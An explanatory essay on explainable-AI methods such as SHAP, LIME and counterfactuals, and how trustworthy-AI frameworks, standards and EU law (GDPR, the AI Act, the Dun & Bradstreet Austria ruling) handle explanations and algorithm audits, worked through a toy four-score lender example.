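# Explainable AI in Trustworthy-AI Programmes and Algorithm Audits

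## Explanations, trustworthy AI and audits: the basic ideas

Explainable AI is a field of research on methods that give people an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's model refused a loan or a hospital's model flagged a scan. An algorithm audit is a systematic evaluation of such a system against stated claims, expectations or standards. Trustworthy AI is the label that governments, standards bodies and companies use for their programmes to make AI lawful, safe and fair. The European Union asks for both explanations and audits in its programme.

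An explanation of a system's decision may help an auditor judge whether the system treats people properly. But the explanation can be wrong, or correct but incomplete, and the organisation under audit often supplies it. Researchers and lawyers disagree about how much weight auditors should put on explanations. Some would rather have auditors test results and ignore reasons, others want models simple enough to read, and others want auditors to look inside the model.

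### Where the three efforts came from

Explainability is an old concern in computing. In the early 1970s, researchers built MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections using hand-written rules and could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Models that learn from data are harder to explain because they depend on thousands or millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Research on explaining them grew in the 2010s, as the public became more worried about the use of models in criminal sentencing and credit. Much of this research served engineers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) observed that machine-learning researchers had mostly wanted to debug models and see which inputs mattered, while legal scholars wanted to know whether a decision was lawful and how to contest it.

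Auditing, by contrast, grew out of civil-rights activism. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how American civic groups and researchers worked together in the 1940s and 1950s to document discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went through the process of looking for a home. Later researchers sent written applications instead of testers. In a well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered over 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each, varying the signals of race. Employers called back markedly fewer of the apparently Black applicants, a difference the study could measure without asking employers for their reasons.

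*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how, in 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the method to algorithms. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recalls an earlier case involving SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines built for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias".

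Trustworthy AI is the newest of the three and began as policy. In 2019 an expert group of the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. The guidelines place explainability under transparency and auditability under accountability (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*), which brought together two lines of work that had developed separately. Both dealt with opaque models that make decisions about people, and policymakers needed a way to check whether anyone followed the principles they had written.

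Verma and colleagues define a system as auditable if outsiders can evaluate it systematically against set standards, whether or not it is explainable. They also count the lack of explainability as a significant barrier to auditing. These claims are compatible, but they don't establish how much an audit loses when no explanation is available.

### A lender with four scores

A toy example makes the terms easier to pin down. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two facts. Income is low (0) or high (1), and postcode is one of two areas, 0 or 1. The whole model fits in a table:

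| | Postcode 0 | Postcode 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income (0) | 20 | 40 |
| High income (1) | 50 | 90 |

The function f(income, postcode) gives the score, with f(0,0) = 20 and f(1,0) = 50. The lender approves anyone who scores 35 or more. Only applicants with a low income in postcode 0 fail.

This is an *interpretable model*, meaning one simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Anyone can see from the table that a high income is worth 30 points in postcode 0 and 50 points in postcode 1. Real credit models usually take many more inputs and combine them in ways that no table could show. The usual name for a model that people cannot follow is a black box, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies it to two different situations: the calculation may be too complicated for a human to understand, or the owner may keep it secret. (The lender could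 make its four numbers a black box of the secret kind just by not publishing them.)

For a black box, the alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that, when the stakes are high, designers should build interpretable models from the start rather than rely on such explanations. The lender is a useful example because its model is readable. One can compare a post-hoc explanation with how the model actually produced the output, which auditors of real systems can seldom do.

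### Sharing out the blame: SHAP and LIME

A *feature attribution* is a post-hoc explanation that estimates how much each input contributed, positively or negatively, to an output. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the output for one case, such as an applicant's score, and a baseline.

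Take the refused applicant, (0,0), and compare her with a reference applicant, (1,1), who scores 90. The gap is 70 points. How much of it is due to income? Start from the reference and lower the income first: the score drops from 90 to 40, so income costs 50 points, and changing the postcode afterwards costs another 20. Now change the postcode first. The score drops from 90 to 50, and income then costs only 30. Income is to blame for 50 points or for 30, depending on the order, because the two inputs interact. The Shapley value is the average over all orders:

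$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, i is the feature being explained, and S ranges over every set of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference's values. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always ½.

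The four values of v come straight from the lender's table. With nothing changed, v = f(1,1) = 90. With only income changed, v = f(0,1) = 40. With only the postcode changed, v = f(1,0) = 50. With both changed, v = f(0,0) = 20. Therefore:

- Income: ½(40 − 90) + ½(20 − 50) = −25 − 15 = **−40**
- Postcode: ½(50 − 90) + ½(20 − 40) = −20 − 10 = **−30**

The shares add up to −70, which equals the gap. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that the Shapley value is the only additive attribution that has this property and also meets two other conditions: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

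The proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it depends on a prior definition of "missing". In the lender's case, a missing feature takes the reference applicant's value. SHAP in its general form instead uses an average, the score one would expect from the model knowing only some of the applicant's features. Either way, a person chooses the comparison, and a different comparison can give different shares. Exact calculation also becomes impractical because the number of subsets doubles with every feature. Twenty features give over a million subsets, so the software has to approximate.

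LIME came a year earlier, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It makes many altered copies of the case in question, runs the model on each, weights the copies by how close they are to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation, and the linear model needs to match the black box only near that case. For the refused applicant, a linear model fitted with equal weight on all four possible applicants assigns 40 points to a high income and 30 to postcode 1. As the weight on the distant applicant (1,1) shrinks towards zero, those figures approach 30 and 20. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty that random sampling adds.

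An early demonstration of LIME shows why explanation methods raised hopes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The model had learned quirks of the dataset, a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

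### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They meant such explanations to help the affected person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and pointed out that none of this requires revealing the model's internal workings.

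The refused applicant in the example has two counterfactuals, each changing a single input:

- With a high income, she would have scored 50 and received the loan.
- With an address in postcode 1, she would have scored 40 and received the loan.

Both statements are true, and neither is more valid than the other. Wachter and colleagues prefer the smallest change that alters the outcome, but comparing a rise in income with a change of address requires a measure of distance, and they say the choice of measure depends on the circumstances. They mention that it may matter whether a person can change the variable at all. A lender could therefore defend reporting only the first statement by arguing that advice about income is more useful than advice to move house.

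The applicant would then have a correct explanation but not know that her postcode counted against her. If most residents of postcode 0 belong to one ethnic minority, an auditor looking for discrimination needs the statement that the lender left out. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals, which would help, but someone still has to choose among the valid explanations, and in practice that is likely to be the lender.

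### Faithful and merely plausible

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. If the lender wrote "your credit history is too short", most applicants would find that plausible, but it would be entirely unfaithful because the model has no such input. "Your income is too low" is faithful but incomplete. Incompleteness and unfaithfulness are different defects, and an auditor has to look for them in different ways.

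Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful possibly the worst case, and imagine a judge who relies on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. People cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

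Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. The equal-weight line from the LIME example gives the four applicants scores of 15, 55, 45 and 85, where the lender's table has 20, 50, 40 and 90. Each score is off by five points, but the line still gets every decision right at the threshold of 35. Whether that is faithful enough depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. The line wouldn't help someone investigating how income and postcode interact, because it leaves that interaction out. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs evidence like any other.

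### What counts as an audit, and who performs it

People use the word "audit" loosely. Vecchione and colleagues complained in 2021 that it had come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Definitions have tightened somewhat since. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) adopts a definition from a recent MIT Press book, which describes an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is stricter and requires an audit to be independent of the team that built the system, examine a specific target, and aim to hold someone accountable.

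*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several purposes for audits: legal compliance, certification, checks on a developer's claims, checks on an organisation's internal practices, and the search for vulnerabilities. These purposes call for different evidence. An audit of the lender might compare approval rates between ethnic groups, test an advertised claim that the score predicts repayment, or find out whether staff ever override the score.

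*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of audit by who carries them out. In a *first-party audit*, the organisation's own staff do the work. Amazon, for example, reviewed an experimental hiring algorithm internally and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. In a *second-party audit*, the organisation hires a contractor. In a *third-party audit*, the auditor is independent of both the developer and its contractors. For example, ProPublica journalists analysed a score for predicting reoffending and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

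The labels matter because they affect how credible an audit seems. When pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, paid for an audit, let its employees co-author the resulting paper and then marketed it as a third-party audit, many researchers objected in an open letter. Researchers also define the labels differently. Cen and Alur call a hired contractor an external auditor, while Birhane and colleagues call the same contractor internal because they count any auditor with a contract as internal. An "external" audit that cleared a system may therefore have been done by a hired contractor or by someone with no contract, so it helps to know who paid.

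### What the auditor gets to see

The remaining variable is access. The three standard terms for it come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines them for AI and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for access to everything that surrounds the model.

| Access | What the auditor can do | At the lender |
| --- | --- | --- |
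| Black box | Send inputs and see outputs | Submit invented applicants and note the scores |
| Grey box | Also see some internal information | See the points for income before the final score |
| White box | Inspect all the internals, such as a neural network's weights and activations, and retrain the model | Read the scoring table |
| Outside the box | See documents, source code, training data and internal test results | Find out why the lender included postcode |

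With black-box access, an auditor can reproduce the whole table for this small model in four queries. A model with thirty two-valued inputs would require over a billion. What the auditor can learn also depends on which outputs the lender reveals. If the lender reveals only "approved" or "refused", the four queries return one refusal and three approvals. With approval counted as 1 and refusal as 0, the Shapley calculation attributes the refusal equally to income and postcode, at −½ each, and no longer shows that income weighs more.

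LIME, the sampling versions of SHAP and counterfactual searches only need to query the model, so an auditor with black-box access can produce explanations without relying on the lender's. An auditor can also find serious problems without using explanations at all. Metaxa's group did this in work that Penn Engineering reported in July 2026. The group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about abortion law and compared them with the actual law in each US state. Accuracy averaged around 78%, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota, and it tended to be lower where the law was more restrictive.

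Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, but Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs much more access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues agree. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), they want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to have secure access to model internals, governance records and staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest level, and consider the top two not yet feasible. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

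## How trustworthy-AI frameworks turn explainability into something to audit

People who write trustworthy-AI frameworks usually treat explainability as a requirement alongside safety, privacy, fairness and human oversight, and think an audit should check for it along with the rest. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a review of toolkits for safety-critical systems, found that the EU, the UK and the OECD emphasise similar core values.

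Supporters of this position argue that people need some account of how a system works to supervise it, contest its decisions and fix its errors, and that organisations tend to neglect principles nobody checks. They don't think an explanation proves that a system is fair. An auditor can't measure explainability directly, as she can an error rate, so she needs a stand-in, such as a document, a test result or a written procedure. What a pass means depends on which stand-in she uses.

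### From a principle to two questions

In its 2019 guidelines, the European expert group wrote that whenever an AI system significantly affects people's lives, it should be possible to demand a timely explanation suited to the listener's expertise. The group acknowledged that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, it accepted other measures: records that let someone trace what the system did, openness to audit, and clear communication about what the system can do. How much an organisation had to explain would depend on the context and how much harm a wrong output could cause.

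The guidelines came with a fairly demanding trial checklist. Developers had to say, for instance, whether they had designed for interpretability from the start and had tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. After a pilot, the group published the final version in 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). This version omits the questions about the choice of model. Its section on explainability has only two questions: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users to find out if they understand those decisions.

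The lender with the four scores would need a sample of its explanations and some survey results to answer yes to both questions. "Users" most naturally means the loan officers who work with the scores, so the lender could answer yes without telling the refused applicant anything. ALTAI is a self-assessment, so nobody outside the lender has to see the evidence. A separate accountability question covers whether independent third parties can audit the system.

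### Records, test results and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and has no pass mark. "Explainable and interpretable" is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. For NIST, explainability concerns the mechanism by which a system works, while interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose. (This is a different sense from that of an interpretable model.)

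Under the framework's Measure 2.9, an assessor could check whether the organisation has explained, validated and documented the model, and interprets its output in context. NIST's companion playbook suggests evidence such as details of the model and the results of testing explanations with users and affected people before deployment, to learn whether they are accurate, clear and understandable. So the lender would need both its explanations and a record that somebody had tested them.

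Singapore went further towards measurement with AI Verify, which the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022. It combines process checks with software that tests a model's fairness, robustness and explainability. For explainability, the software calculates feature attributions with SHAP and shows which inputs influence the model most. The process checks call for documents, such as a record of why the company chose this kind of model and what trade-offs it considered. The lender would run the software on its own computers and receive a report with a chart showing how much income and postcode influence its model. AI Verify sets no threshold for judging the chart, and its developers warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. For large language models, the foundation that maintains AI Verify offers a separate tool, Project Moonshot, which uses benchmarks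 and attempts to provoke bad behaviour instead of feature attributions.

ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Outside certifiers can award a certificate to organisations that meet it. One annex lists transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation may adopt. Another lists 38 controls, including technical documentation and information for users. The organisation must state which controls it applies and justify any it leaves out. A certifier would want to see that statement, the risk and impact assessments, the internal audit reports, and evidence that staff follow the procedures. The certificate covers the management system, so a certifier could award it without comparing any of the lender's explanations with the scoring table.

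The same bodies address explanations directly in ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 technical specification that describes what different people want from an explanation and which methods might provide it. BSI, the British standards body, presents it as a practical framework for explaining decisions to the people they affect and to the professionals who use the system. It is guidance, so an assessor can ask whether the lender considered it but can't certify the lender against it.

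### Europe's unfinished transparency standard

A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than any of these. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing such standards at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, authorities presume that a system meets the law's requirements if it complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who disputes this has to prove that the system does not meet them. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and logging.

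EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, records that it took legal effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission had wanted a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system the AI Act requires. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't assume it has met the European requirement.

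The part on transparency, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. The committee has rearranged the series while writing it. In March 2026 ISS, the Serbian standards institute, still listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. That part now covers only human oversight, and the German public had until 7 October to comment on it, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The part on logging went out for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

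The whole standards programme is late. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that some delayed drafts could be published after a favourable round of comments, without the usual final vote. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards would arrive only by April 2027 and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case they weren't ready by then. The drafting process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for the standards bodies to work more openly, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The European Commission (2026) replied to her inquiry in writing, and the inquiry ended without a finding of maladministration.

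In the meantime, companies have a shared vocabulary in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), which sets out the kinds of information that different people may need about a system. An assessor could use it to spot missing information, but it brings no presumption that a system is lawful. Nobody can yet say how good an explanation must be to satisfy the European standard.

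### Auditing against ethical principles

Some organisations promise more than standards and laws require. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) proposes holding them to those promises through ethics-based auditing, which checks an organisation's systems and procedures against ethical principles. An auditor can review a system's source code, the effects of its outputs, or the reasoning behind its decisions, where explanations matter most.

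Mökander and Floridi think the auditor's job is to bring out the values that designers have built into a system, so that others can compare them with the principles the organisation says it holds. They don't expect the auditor to settle what is ethical. If the lender had promised never to judge people by where they live, an ethics-based audit would treat its use of postcodes as a problem even if the law allowed it. They also want auditing to be continuous, because systems change after launch, and to cover the whole system, including the people who act on its outputs. They accept that auditing can't replace regulation.

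Evidence about how this works in practice is fairly limited. Mökander and Floridi followed the drug company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. The main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large company, which better explanation software would not have solved. Staff had to agree on common standards across units that made their own decisions, settle which systems the audit covered, and find a way to measure whether anything had improved.

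*The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) draws on interviews with 34 people involved in AI ethics audits in seven countries. The audits followed roughly the same stages as financial audits, but most did little to involve affected people, had no good measure of success and produced little external reporting. Auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected principles that are harder to treat as technical problems. Schiff and colleagues trace this to regulators' emphasis on managing technical risks. Interviewees also struggled with poor data infrastructure, too few staff, and rules so vague that they had to work out the meaning themselves.

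So explainability was getting plenty of attention from auditors. What they lacked was agreement on which kind of explanation is good enough.

### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) developed a five-step procedure for scoring how well each explanation method suits each explanation duty in the AI Act.

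1. They collected 30 surveys of explainable AI, which together covered over 100 methods, and concentrated on the methods that at least ten of the surveys cited. The final comparison has ten methods, all of which work without access to a model's internals.
2. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. ChatGPT produced first drafts of the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one of them after checking the literature.
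3. A legal expert on the team read the Act to decide which properties each duty demands. A mandatory property has weight 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5.
4. They excluded methods that do the wrong job. LIME explains single decisions, for example, so it can't serve where the Act calls for documentation of the whole model.
5. They calculated a weighted average within each group of properties, then a plain average across the groups that the duty requires.

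Written out, the last step is

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s x_s}{\sum_s \lambda_s}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} w_p$$

where x is a method's rating on property s divided by five, λ is the legal weight of that property, w is the result for one group p, and n is the number of groups required. Article 86 of the Act, on explanations for people affected by a decision, involves all three groups. These are the ratings for SHAP, LIME and Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules:

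| Property | Group | Weight | SHAP | Anchors | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes nothing irrelevant | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Omits nothing relevant | Faithfulness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Stable under small changes | Robustness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard to manipulate | Robustness | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Short | Complexity | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Score** | | | **0.80** | **0.68** | **0.40** |

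SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. Anchors scores better on brevity but much worse on robustness, because its random search can return different rules for similar cases. LIME ranks last among the nine qualifying methods. SHAP also scores highest for the duties to inform and equip the people who operate a system (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues suggest using SHAP, or a related rule-based method called RuleSHAP, as the main evidence, and using simpler rules or trees to present it to readers.

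The ranking did not change when the researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. They did not report a similar test of the ratings, which are more subjective. Under Article 86, one extra point for brevity raises a method's score by almost 0.07. Anchors scores 0.68 and three other methods, including RuleSHAP, score 0.67, so one rater changing a rating could reorder all the methods below SHAP. SHAP's lead is safer, but its top ratings for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful.

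They also warn that the scores don't prove legal compliance and only show how a method compares with the others tested. They name as future work testing whether the scores track what lawyers and engineers need in real deployments, which nobody has done yet. In my view, the lender's case has a more basic limit, because an auditor has to judge a particular explanation and the score rates only the method that produced it.

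Suppose the lender, in good faith, uses SHAP to compare the refused applicant with an approved applicant from her own area. The reference score is now 50, and hers is 20. The two applicants differ only in income, so SHAP assigns all 30 missing points to income and none to postcode. The calculation is correct and the method still scores 0.80, yet she would have received the loan if her address had been in postcode 1.

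### Explanations that pass and still mislead

The weakness goes beyond SHAP. An assessor can confirm that an explanation exists without learning whether it is true or useful. ALTAI's user survey would not help, since users can find an explanation plausible even if it misrepresents how the model reached its decision. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the lender's procedures, which might reliably get letters out on time even if the letters are misleading.

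NIST's own researchers recognised the gap before the framework came out. Their *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats giving an explanation, making it meaningful to its audience and making it accurate as separate principles, so a system can satisfy the first with an explanation that is both wrong and unintelligible. The fourth principle is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for.

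Defenders of the frameworks can reply that this calls for a better checklist. An assessor could test an explanation by changing the inputs and watching the output. At the lender, she would resubmit the refused application with the other postcode, see the score rise from 20 to 40, and reject an explanation that gave postcode no share. NIST's playbook already recommends that organisations test whether explanations are accurate.

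They can also reply that explanations were never meant to be the only evidence in an audit. O'Shaughnessy points to SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models, which advised using a variety of tests because any single one is rarely sufficient. O'Shaughnessy thinks explanations fit well into such a scheme, where several individually inconclusive pieces of evidence can together justify a decision about a model. The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning that independent people with enough skill and influence to get a model changed should criticise it at every stage. At the lender, comparing approval rates by area could expose the postcode effect that the explanation missed.

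Both replies are good, but they depend on someone who has a reason to doubt the explanation and the power to act on that doubt. O'Shaughnessy, drawing on work by Metcalf and colleagues, notes that when only developers use explanations, the same people supply the information, judge it and decide what to do about it. ALTAI allows this, and so does AI Verify when a company tests itself. Government supervisors watch banks closely, but no supervisor reads the answers of a lender that fills in ALTAI for its own files. That lender could answer every question correctly and still defeat the purpose of the list.

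## What the law requires to be explained and what it requires to be audited

Unlike a voluntary checklist, a law can entitle a person to an explanation and give an authority the power to check the system. European and American law do both, but mostly through separate provisions. A refused applicant can ask the lender for an explanation, and a regulator can ask for documents, test results or proof that somebody has assessed the system. The law rarely requires anyone to check that the explanation given to the applicant matches the model that the assessor examined. Some laws impose only one of the two duties. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of certain hiring software but does not entitle rejected candidates to reasons.

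### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person contest the decision, give their point of view and have a human intervene. Article 15 lets people ask what an organisation does with their data. If the organisation makes automated decisions of this kind, its answer must include "meaningful information about the logic involved".

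Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which left a gap in credit scoring, where an agency calculates the score and a bank decides. The agency could say it had made no decision, and the bank could say it didn't know how the score worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed most of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. In such cases the agency, which knows how the score works, owes the explanation.

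### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA ruling left open what the explanation must contain. The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, identified as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data-protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

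In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The company had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic facts about her equally, but she couldn't tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The company disclosed nothing more after the ruling, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already disclosed enough.

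CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which saw clear signs that the company's explanation was contrary to the facts. According to the information the company had sent her, her credit standing was very good, but the actual assessment had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

It appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data behind the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
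- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had given CK on each factor
- the exact intervals within which different facts earn the same value, such as an age band
- so that CK could check the rest, a list of scores that the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers.

An auditor would ask for this kind of evidence. Suppose the lender with the four scores gave its refused applicant the scoring table. She could confirm that a low income in postcode 0 leads to a score of 20, but not that the lender uses this table. If she also had a list of other recent scores, she might find that someone else with a low income in postcode 0 had scored 40, and she would know that something was wrong.

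The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The company must explain the calculation however complex it is. The Court said in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

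The Court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed eight years earlier, and it has the same weakness, because the lender could truthfully tell its refused applicant about her income without mentioning her postcode. The Court didn't specify how many variations an explanation has to cover. The applicant would still have a decent argument against the lender, because it would be hiding one of the facts it used.

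The Court considered two possible reasons for the apparently false explanation. The company might have failed to send CK the profile it had made for the phone operator, in which case her ordinary right to a copy of her data would solve the problem. If the two results did differ, the company had to explain the difference and describe how it had reached the one actually used, so an explanation has to be true. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check for herself that the explanation was true, but the Court of Justice did not include that in its answer. It confirmed only that she could check the accuracy of the personal data, such as her date of birth, which does not necessarily let her check whether the company used the data as it says.

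The Court put intelligibility first because the main purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions, and few customers could do that with a formula. But CK's case shows that information can be easy to understand and still not help someone contest a decision, as with the statement that her credit was very good.

### Who may see a trade secret

Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of comparison scores might.

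A formula that is too complex for the customer can therefore still reach a judge with access to an expert. This is the closest the right to an explanation comes to an audit, but the purpose of handing over the information is to decide how much the customer sees. The Court did not tell authorities to test the explanation against the formula while they had both. They could do so on their own initiative, because the GDPR lets them demand any information they need for their work.

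The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws. The part on AI took effect in July 2026, when the rest of the package was not yet law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect fraud. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own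 scoring model is both.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to supply information that helps explain its output. Because of the words "where applicable", a system need not come with SHAP or any other explanation method. A bank that buys a credit model can use Article 13 to learn how to read the scores, but an applicant the bank refuses can't use it.

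Under the current text of Article 86 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), the deployer must give a person affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision, and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, had legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and in their view harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt.

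Unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 86 doesn't require the computer to have decided alone. If a loan officer reads the score, studies the rest of the file and refuses the application without drawing strongly on the score, the GDPR's right may not apply, but Article 86 could. But Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decision-making, welcomes the article but argues that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

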